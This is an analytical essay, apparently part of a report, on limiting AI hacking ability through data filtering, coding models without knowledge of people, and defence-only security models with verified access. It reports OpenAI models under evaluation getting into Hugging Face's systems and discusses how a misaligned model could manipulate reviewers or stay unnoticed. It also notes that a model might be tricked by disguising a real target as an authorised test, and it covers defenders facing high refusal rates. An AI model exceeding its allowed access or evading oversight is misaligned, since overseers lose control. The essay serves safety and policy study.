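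Suppression would also need a clear boundary between the unwanted subject and its neighbours. Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine without much extra harm to biology. In their largest model, the error measure rose by 4.09 on medical questions and by 0.59 on biology questions, and filtering alone would have caused most of the rise on biology. Exploit writing and its closest neighbour, debugging, may overlap more than medicine and biology do, because both involve working out why a program misbehaves on a strange input. Moonshot deliberately kept its debugging tasks, as any company selling a coding model would, and K3.1 Pro may have learned from them part of what the filter was supposed to remove.

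## Code models without knowledge of people

A developer could instead remove what a coding model knows about people and keep everything it knows about programs, including bugs and debugging. This would be meant to guard against misalignment. A model with aims of its own would have to get past the people who oversee it, and if it knew nothing about them, it might be unable to manipulate them. The restriction would do little against criminals, who can supply whatever understanding of victims and defenders the model lacks.

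### Why ignorance of people might be safer

A human model is any part of an AI system that represents how people think, decide or behave. In 2019 the researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that AI safety needed more work on systems without human models. Most practical safety proposals at the time had an AI learn people's preferences from what they say, do or approve of.

One of their reasons is that people can check an AI's work more reliably if the AI doesn't know what they find convincing. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit network, and the plan looks good to the people who check it. If the AI knows only about transport, the plan probably is good. If it also knows what convinces the checkers, it may have produced a bad plan that appeals to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past papers for an exam, which makes a high mark weaker evidence that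 the student knows the subject.

The same applies to code review. Suppose half of the programs a model writes are sound, and reviewers approve every sound program and a share *b* of the flawed ones. The chance that an approved program is sound is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*b*) = 1 / (1 + *b*)

To use invented numbers, this is 91% if reviewers let through one flawed program in ten, but 53% if the model understands reviewers well enough to get nine in ten past them. Removing human models would not solve the problem completely, because developers who keep adjusting a system until its results look right also select for results that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker.

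They also worry about ordinary bugs. An AI built to satisfy human preferences could do terrible things if a programmer got a sign wrong, whereas an AI built to solve puzzles would probably do something less cruel. OpenAI once made this kind of mistake while training a language model. A change to the code reversed the reward, and the model learned to write only the sexually explicit text that human raters were told to rate lowest. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

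Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about manipulation is the most relevant to hacking. They say that a good psychological model of humans makes it much easier to manipulate people, hide from them, and break into supposedly secure systems, because it helps to predict people's mistakes and the loopholes they overlook. For break-ins, this is a claim about designer knowledge. "Much easier" seems too strong for finding and exploiting flaws, since fuzzers use no psychology and reverse engineers mostly used it to decide where to look.

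In 2020 Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, described a design called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in these subjects and examine its internal workings to make sure that it was not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger hoped that such a model would be much worse at deceiving people. It would perhaps also be less likely to develop goals of its own, since a model that predicts goal-directed creatures may become more like them. He did not expect the design to give the model good aims. A powerful enough STEM AI might still have goals that conflict with human interests, or build other AI systems that do reason about people.

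### Would such a model be useful?

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, replied to Kumar and Garrabrant that an AI built without human models will necessarily perform much worse. Each bit of information about what we want halves the number of behaviours the AI has to choose between, so twenty bits are enough to pick one behaviour out of about a million. Shah argued that an AI needs many bits to do what we want in a complicated situation, and that an AI with that much information understands people well, even if nobody set out to build a human model.

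In programming, precise tests partly get around this problem. They give the model a lot of information about what the program should do, and the model can pass them without knowing why anyone wants them passed. Making a list sort faster requires hardly any psychology, but making a checkout page less confusing requires quite a lot, because the model has to know what confuses people.

Shah and Garrabrant discussed the subject again in 2021, when Shah was at DeepMind. Garrabrant's main reason had changed. Garrabrant thought it might be feasible to distinguish a model thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but it seemed hopeless to distinguish a model thinking about people for honest reasons from one planning to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

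Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but was much more optimistic about oversight in general. Shah proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models humans, and argued that a system's position depends mostly on its task. Physics would be low on the scale and marketing high. Programming tasks fall at different points, since writing a compiler is close to physics and building an online shop is close to marketing.

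Shah conceded that an AI picks up more information about its supervisors when they judge its reasoning and not just its results. This is one of the main ways to supervise a technical model. By Shah's admittedly made-up figures, it might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but add only 1% in a marketing system.

Garrabrant and Shah both thought the approach would probably fail. Garrabrant wanted people to investigate it anyway, because the alternatives also looked bad. Shah preferred to improve systems that do model humans, and worried about what would happen as a STEM AI became more capable. A system somewhat smarter than humans might be fairly safe if it had no knowledge of people, but a far smarter one could seek more resources, find that people control those resources, learn about people quickly and then act against them. Hubinger also pointed out that a model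 without knowledge of people can't help researchers align the next model with human wishes.

### What offensive ability would remain

Suppose that a developer managed to remove all knowledge of people from a coding model. The four kinds of knowledge would fare very differently.

| Kind | What the model would keep | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| System | Everything | Nothing |
| Specification | Rules that appear in code, tests and technical standards | Unwritten expectations, such as who should see a patient's file |
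| Designer | Patterns of common bugs | Any idea of why people make them |
| Opponent | How automatic defences work | How a security team interprets an alert and what it does next |

This leads to a prediction for each of the three activities. These predictions are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections, not experimental results.

**Exploit development** should hardly suffer, because it depends almost entirely on system knowledge.

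A code model without knowledge of people should be somewhat worse at vulnerability research. It could still find memory errors, and it could find many logic errors by comparing code with its tests or one part of a program with another. It would miss behavior that is a flaw only because it violates what people expect, unless somebody told it the rule being broken.

A code model without knowledge of people should lose the most ability at intrusion planning, but only when someone is defending the network. The loss should be small on an undefended network like The Last Ones.

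In the example with the mail server and the backup server, a model with no concept of an opponent would always choose the mail server, and a defender who knew this could hold its success rate to 18%. However, game theory is mathematics, so a model given the numbers and the defender's aim could calculate the random mixture that guarantees 36% without any knowledge of people. It would miss only the extra success that comes from knowing how a particular analyst behaves.

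A developer who wanted to prevent this would have to remove reasoning about agents in general. Garrabrant called such reasoning already scary, though less so than reasoning about humans, and Shah would also have excluded it. But a coding model can't easily do without it. Cryptographers define security as a game between an attacker and a defender, and Dullien's proof about the server with the flipped bit uses such a game. The restriction would therefore make the model worse at one of the main methods of proving that software is safe.

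### People in the source code

Real training data would make the removal much less complete. *Structured Generative Models of Natural Source Code* (2014) studies "natural source code", which humans write for other humans to understand. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) reports a similar view from the software researcher Abram Hindle and colleagues, that most programs serve to communicate with other programmers as much as to instruct a machine.

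Some of this communication is easy to spot. Programmers choose names that explain what a function is for, and they write comments for whoever has to change the code later. They attach a message to each change, in which they might admit that it is a hurried repair. In bug reports, users complain and developers argue about who is at fault. A developer could delete all of this text, and the experiments with renamed functions and deleted comments suggest that a model could still find most flaws.

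Other traces are in what the program does. A payment system may let managers approve expenses but not their own. A model trained on this rule can learn that organisations have managers, and perhaps that managers sometimes cheat. A programmer who makes a login page lock an account after five wrong passwords presumably expects strangers to try guessing them. Spam filters and fraud detectors describe dishonest behaviour in detail, and the rules of an intrusion detection system record how defenders think attackers behave. This code contains knowledge of opponents, and removing that knowledge would leave a model unable to write a decent login page.

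The model also needs ordinary language to take instructions. A company could sell a model that accepts only formal specifications, but few customers would choose it over one that accepts instructions in English.

### What models learn from code

The nearest thing to a test is a model trained mainly on code. *StarCoder* (2023) describes one with 15.5 billion parameters, built by the BigCode research community. Even so, about 20% of its training tokens were natural language, mostly documentation and discussions of bugs and proposed features. The table compares the base version with a general language model of similar size, LLaMA-13B.

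| Test | StarCoder's base version | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 34.2% | 46.9% |
| Questions about a passage, asked as a conversation (out of 1) | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Prefers a stereotype to its opposite (50% is neutral) | 55.5% | 63.4% |
| Prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one | 86.2% | 87.6% |

The code model knew much less about the world than the other model and had learned fewer stereotypes, but it recognised a sensible English sentence almost as often. With a suitable prompt, it could also act as a technical assistant without having been trained to follow instructions, so it must have learned something about how people ask for help and how others answer. The comparison gives only a rough idea of what a code model knows about people, because the two models differed in more than their training text and none of these tests measures the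 ability to manipulate anyone.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, controlled the training text much more carefully. They trained small models, of about 374 million parameters, on different mixtures of code and English. In one set, the total amount of text stayed the same, so more code meant less English, with code making up to 90% of the text. In the other, they kept the amount of English the same and added code, up to half of the total.

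One of their tests comes fairly close to measuring knowledge of people, because the model has to work out what a speaker means by an indirect answer. For example, someone asks "But aren't you afraid?" and is told that sharks never attack anybody, which means no. Models did worse on this test, and on general knowledge, as the share of code rose. This happened in both sets, so seeing less English was not the only reason. More code improved arithmetic and some tasks with highly structured answers.

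This suggests that training heavily on code weakens some understanding of people. But the models were tiny by current standards, even the mixture with the most code was 10% English, and Petty and colleagues left the comments in the code. They suspect that separating code from English more cleanly might produce larger effects. They also warn that a model trained on hardly any English may be less useful even for programming, because it can't understand what users ask for.

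Designer knowledge seems harder to keep out of a code model. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI, on places where programmers had once made a mistake in a single statement. Codex helped avoid some of these mistakes, but it reproduced the known bug up to twice as often as the known correct code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on code that is easy to get wrong. The models gave correct and faulty answers about equally often, and 44.44% of their bugs were identical to ones people had made before.

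A model that repeats programmers' mistakes has learned something about what programmers get wrong. The models in these studies were also trained on ordinary text, but that hardly explains why they would copy a particular bug word for word. The copying may be only memorisation, and writing a bug is different from recognising one. To search for bugs, a model has to distinguish the mistake from the correct version. It could learn this from a project's history, which contains the code before and after each repair. A code model would therefore probably keep the most useful part of designer knowledge, the patterns of mistakes, even if it had not learned that tired people forget things.

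### Training narrowly, or cutting people out later

One experiment gives some reason to doubt that a model trained only on code would learn to program well. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on an artificial task: determining whether the number of ones among 16 particular bits is odd or even. When they trained 40 networks on this task alone, none learned it within two billion examples. When they added four easier tasks, each requiring the same calculation for a different four of the 16 bits, 27 of the 40 networks learned the hard task, probably because a network can solve the four small problems first and combine the answers.

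Programming might depend on broader skills in a similar way. For instance, stories about people could help a model learn to keep track of several things at once, which it also needs to do to follow a program. Nobody knows how far this is true. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and they point out that developers can train a self-driving car without a library of text.

The alternative is to train a model on everything and remove its knowledge of people afterwards. In a related experiment, Michaud and colleagues tried to delete neurons from a network so that it kept one skill and lost another. The two skills often shared neurons, though how many depended on the random numbers with which training began. Some of the unwanted skill also came back after a little more training. Separation worked much better when the researchers first retrained the network on the wanted skill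 with a penalty that pushed unneeded neurons towards zero.

Knowledge of minds in a language model looks harder to isolate. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, examined "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else believes. In a typical question, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with the label "chocolate" and doesn't look inside, and the model has to say what Sam thinks is in it. Wu and colleagues did the following:

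1. They identified the parameters to which success on such questions was most sensitive.
2. They excluded the ones that mattered most for predicting ordinary text.
3. They replaced the remaining ones with an average value.

Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters made it much worse at these theory-of-mind questions. Most of the models also did worse on a general test of knowledge and understanding, and they became less accurate at copying out a sequence of text. The affected parameters help the models keep track of where words are, so Wu and colleagues had damaged something that several abilities share, not a separate store of knowledge about minds. A coding model has to keep track of positions too, so a developer who tried to remove its theory of mind this way might well make it worse at programming.

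### Harm without deception

Even if the separation worked, there would be a serious objection to relying on it:

1. An AI system can do great harm by breaking into computers and misusing them, without deceiving anyone.
2. Finding and exploiting the necessary flaws depends mainly on system and specification knowledge.
3. A useful coding model must keep both.
4. Therefore a useful coding model without human models could still do great harm.

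The third premise is hard to deny, and the second has good support, especially for exploits. A system that disables a hospital's computers illustrates the first. It needs access to the machines, but it doesn't need to understand the doctors or even know that it is attacking a hospital.

Someone who favours the restriction could reply that the first premise covers only short or unopposed attacks. To gain lasting control of a well-guarded organisation, a misaligned model would have to stay unnoticed for weeks and respond to people looking for it. Scholars such as Gartzke and Lindsay regard deception as central to such operations. The organisation could be the model's own developer, the case that worries Kumar and Garrabrant most. A model without knowledge of what its overseers find suspicious should be easier to catch.

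This seems right, but it protects only organisations where somebody is paying attention. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These were general-purpose models, so the incident doesn't show how a model without knowledge of people would have done.

The restriction might also not last once the model is in use. A coding agent reads documentation, bug reports and messages from its users, which all contain information about people. The honeypot tests suggest that a few specific clues can make an AI attacker far better at spotting a trap. To keep a capable agent ignorant of people, its developer would have to filter everything it reads in use as well as its training text, which would prevent it from doing much of what programmers want.

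Lacking knowledge of people also makes a model less safe. Whether it should help with a request often depends on why the person is making it. A company testing its own network and a criminal may ask for the same exploit, and the difference is who owns the network and whether the owner has agreed. A model without knowledge of ownership, consent or lying cannot tell the two requests apart, so it would have to refuse both or help with both.

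## Security models limited to defence: where a line can be drawn

A model built for security work regularly gets ambiguous requests like these. Developers want it to find and fix flaws without helping anyone attack. In practice this has often meant refusing defenders' requests, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders meet high refusal rates across the leading models. Whether the line can be drawn in a better place depends on what attacking requires that defending does not.

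### Six tasks in order

| Task | What it adds | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a class of flaw | How such errors usually arise and what they do | System, some designer |
| Find a flaw in a particular program | What this program does and which rule it should keep | System and specification |
| Show that it causes a crash | An input that reaches the faulty code | System |
| Build a working exploit | How memory is arranged and what the mitigations check | System |
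| Plan an intrusion | Who is watching and how they will respond | Opponent |
| Write a patch | What the program must go on doing for its legitimate users | Specification |

Finding a flaw and exploiting it both require knowledge of the system. Exploiting it requires more, often far more, so a line between the two tasks would separate different amounts of the same kind of knowledge. Knowledge of the opponent becomes important only when someone plans an intrusion. People usually patch last, but patching doesn't depend on writing an exploit or planning an intrusion. OpenSSL's developers could fix Heartbleed by adding a length check, whether or not anyone could extract a server's private key.

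In principle, a defensive model could explain, find, demonstrate and patch flaws but be no good at exploits or intrusions. Some models in early 2026 came fairly close to this by accident. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a rough description. On ExploitGym, which uses a different set of flaws, the same model succeeded in only 4% of tasks.

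That gap has narrowed considerably. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work. It reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 exploits in the same set-up.

### When the demonstration is already the exploit

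In the toy program described earlier, one input wrote a 1 at position 100, just past the end of the table. If nothing uses that cell, the flaw is harmless. But suppose the cell records whether the user is an administrator, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. The same input then gives its sender administrator powers, so a tester who sends it to show that the flaw exists has also exploited it.

Most real exploits take many more steps. But to find out whether a flaw matters, the tester has to look at what lies beyond the table and what the program does with it, and an exploit developer would start the same way.

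Simply repairing a memory error that causes a crash is often sensible, since the fix may be one line, but defenders face too many flaws to repair them all as they arrive. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes findings as arriving faster than teams can fix them. With Claude Mythos Preview's help, Mozilla shipped 271 extra fixes for Firefox in its April release, more than 20 times its monthly average. Somebody has to decide what to fix first, and skill at exploiting flaws helps with that. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's tests on Firefox showed that 30 known issues were more severe than previously reported. Epoch AI suspects that better judgement of severity was part of Mythos Preview's advantage.

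Anthropic also offers a triage tool that reads the surrounding code to assess whether a flaw is exploitable. The user doesn't receive an exploit, but the assessment still requires knowledge of what attack would work.

### Sixteen people who write demonstrations

For their 2026 USENIX Security conference paper *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write proof-of-concept exploits, which are pieces of code built to show that a flaw is exploitable. The interviewees included penetration testers, independent researchers and company security staff from five continents, and each had built at least one such exploit from start to finish. Most interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Where possible, the team checked interviewees' claims against public vulnerability records or watched a demonstration on a shared screen.

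The most relevant finding is that proofs of concept form a continuum, from code that only crashes a program to a finished weapon. The participants disagreed about what counts as a proof of concept. One accepted only automated code that "anyone can run and get the same results". Another's ideal was code that gives complete control of a machine once the user types in its address.

A third participant described moving along the continuum while developing an exploit for a single flaw. The first version only demonstrates the problem, but a robust one should eventually automate every step, so that the vendor can use it to make a repair or a red team (people who attack an organisation with its permission) can use it in a test. Automation helps both the vendor and a criminal because the exploit then works reliably for someone who didn't write it. One participant also built pauses into an attack on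 a database to avoid crashing the system, a precaution an intruder would want too, since crashes attract attention.

People also don't stop once the vendor has enough information. One participant called the weaponised version "the most fun" to write. Al Alsadi and colleagues argue that the pleasure of technical mastery leads to both more thorough work and more dangerous code.

The participants thought about other people mostly when deciding what to do with a finished exploit. One rarely gave vendors the real code because they had heard of submitted code appearing online a few days later. Another kept messages to vendors friendly because threats bring lawyers. A third published the code after Microsoft ignored a report, and a patch arrived three days later. These judgements about how people will respond affect who gets hurt, but they don't help anyone write the exploit.

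No natural break separates a demonstration from a weapon, at least in the work the sixteen volunteers described. Self-reports from so few volunteers can't show how common each point on the continuum is.

### What a patch gives away

The toy program's developer repairs it by changing one number, so that the program stops if *p* is greater than 99 instead of 100. Anyone who compares the two versions can see that older copies mishandle position 100. One participant in Al Alsadi and colleagues' study looks for flaws this way, by comparing a vendor's old and new releases. The difference may be a single line, and the method works even if the vendor never said what the update was for.

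A patch therefore protects the copies that people update and exposes the rest. Al Alsadi and colleagues cite a case in which attackers exploited a vulnerability 22 minutes after its disclosure.

Patch-writing tools tend to do other tasks as well. Anthropic describes one that searches the code for other instances of the same mistake, which is vulnerability research. It also writes a regression test to check that the flaw has not come back, and such a test will normally contain an input that triggers the flaw. So a tool that sounds purely defensive may do the second and third tasks in the table as part of doing the last.

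One of the more promising lines limits what the user receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and give the user only a specific result, such as a patch or an alert. The user can't ask the model for an exploit, which is a real obstacle for a criminal who wants a finished attack. But someone could submit a copy of an open-source program that thousands of companies run, and work out the flaws from the suggested patches before anybody has applied them. Anthropic intends its own scanner for code that the customer owns, and it and its partners have measures against abuse, but ownership is hard to check when anyone may copy the code.

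### Sorting the requests

In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic sorts risky requests into three groups:

- *Prohibited use*, where a harmless purpose is very rare, such as writing computer worms (programs that spread by themselves).
- *High-risk dual use*, where some purposes are harmless but an attacker could do significant harm, such as exploit development.
- *Dual use*, where harmless purposes are frequent, such as finding vulnerabilities.

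The groups are based on how often a request is innocent and how much damage it could do if it isn't, not on the kind of knowledge involved. Anthropic planned to block the first group in generally available models, and the second in many or most cases. This puts the line between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, where the table shows only a difference of degree. A line there can still be useful, as speed limits are, but some requests will always fall just on the wrong side of it. Anthropic concedes in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that making safeguards both strong and precise enough is a major challenge, because the same work has helpful and destructive uses.

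In OpenAI's safeguards, the line between defence and attack has little to do with what a model knows. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in a popular web toolkit. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers harmless alternatives, such as a program that checks which version is installed. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit. When the user then asks to try it on a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses even the verified defender, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and reports success against a test service.

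Both requests involve the same flaw and differ only in the target. The second includes the website's address but not its owner, and whether the test is legal depends on who owns the site. OpenAI adds that it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

The next generation shows the same thing in numbers. OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. The Blue tier removes the external filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Red tier gives access to the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting round a login:

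| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters hardly changed anything, so the refusals that GPT-5.6 Sol learned in training must have been enough to stop nearly all of these requests. The model had the ability to carry them out, since it outperformed the specialised model on ExploitBench with Blue access and the standard length limit. Presumably it attempted the benchmark because the tasks looked like an authorised test. If so, an attacker might get its help by making a real target look like one too.

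Specialised training adds some skill. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 42.4% for the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI ran the two tests the same way, most of the ability was already in the general model.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company has also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This is a sensible precaution after OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems. It guards against a model that goes further than its user wants, but not against a user who sets the scope dishonestly.

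### Sorting the customers

If a request doesn't reveal whether the work is legitimate, a developer can try to find out who is asking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access, which the company introduced in October:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
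| Red Team | Penetration testing, exploit development, imitating known attackers | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Attack tests on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, after a review involving the US government | Up to 25 |

Reviewing code and patching known issues require no special access. Some things remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

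An in-house red team has to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation supplies the information missing from OpenAI's example. The developer asks for evidence before the conversation starts, so the model doesn't have to infer whether the user is honest.

The boundary between the first two tiers still falls in the middle of Al Alsadi and colleagues' continuum, where "confirming vulnerabilities" and "exploit development" may be done in the same afternoon. Individuals can apply only for the Defense tier, so an independent researcher who wants help with a full exploit has to join or found an organisation. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes the broader point that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

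Verification establishes who people are, but it is an imperfect guide to what they will do. One of the 16 exploit writers used to sell exploits and once kept quiet about a flaw in Facebook's chat for about two months because it was personally useful, but now prefers to report flaws. Another helped write a full exploit that ended up in the wrong hands and affected several organisations. Given histories like these, it seems wise that Anthropic requires data retention from its verified customers, with some exemptions, so that it can monitor for misuse.

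### A definition that mentions the defender

Governments faced this problem before AI companies did. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its lists in 2013. The term covers software designed "to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools', or to defeat 'protective countermeasures'". The software must also extract or change data, or divert a program so that it runs instructions supplied from outside.

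The first half of the definition refers to a defender, but the defences listed in the accompanying notes all work automatically. The monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls, and the countermeasures include sandboxes and randomised memory layouts. An attacker gets past these mostly with system knowledge, so the reference to a defender does not show that the rules treat hacking as strategic. The definition also leaves out some serious attacks. A bare Heartbleed exploit would arguably not count, because it extracts data but does not try to hide and defeats no countermeasure of this kind.

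The controls cover systems and software for generating, controlling or delivering intrusion software, and the technical know-how for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The control on know-how alarmed researchers, who might have needed an export licence to explain an exploit to a vendor in another country. In 2017 the member states exempted know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The same explanation can now be exempt or not depending on who receives it and why.

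OpenAI moved in a similar direction in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the company as focusing less on what models can do and more on verifying who gets access. Al Alsadi and colleagues recommend much the same approach for the law, which would protect good-faith researchers based on their intent and choice of target, regardless of how sophisticated the exploit is.

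### Where the technical or strategic label helps

| Line | What it restricts | Does the label help? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hacking data from training, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro | What the model knows | Yes, in choosing what to remove |
| Filters and trained refusals | What the model may do | Somewhat, for intrusions |
| Products that return only a patch or an alert | What the model may do for the user | No |
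| Verified access | Who may use the model | No |
| Wassenaar's exemptions | Who may receive know-how, and for what purpose | No |

Classifying hacking as technical knowledge or knowledge of an opponent helps most with restrictions on knowledge, because a developer who filters training data has to sort it by subject. However, this sorting works poorly for a defensive security model, because finding and patching flaws requires knowledge of systems and specifications, and writing an exploit requires little else. A developer could leave out the more specialised exploitation techniques, but the model would then be worse at judging which flaws are urgent.

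Knowledge of an opponent looks easier for a defensive model to do without than technical knowledge, since most people who want to repair software never need help avoiding detection. OpenAI kept blocking stealth, persistence (making access last), the theft of logins and attacks on other people's systems, even for the verified defenders in its May programme. Stealth depends on what defenders notice, so in this case a rule about permitted actions does follow the boundary between technical and strategic knowledge.

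Some defenders, though, such as people who write detection rules, have to know how intruders avoid detection, and Anthropic's Red Team tier allows customers to imitate known attackers. The organisation whose VPN logs showed sessions jumping between two addresses could have learned beforehand whether anyone would notice such jumps, but only by hiring someone to break in and try not to get caught.
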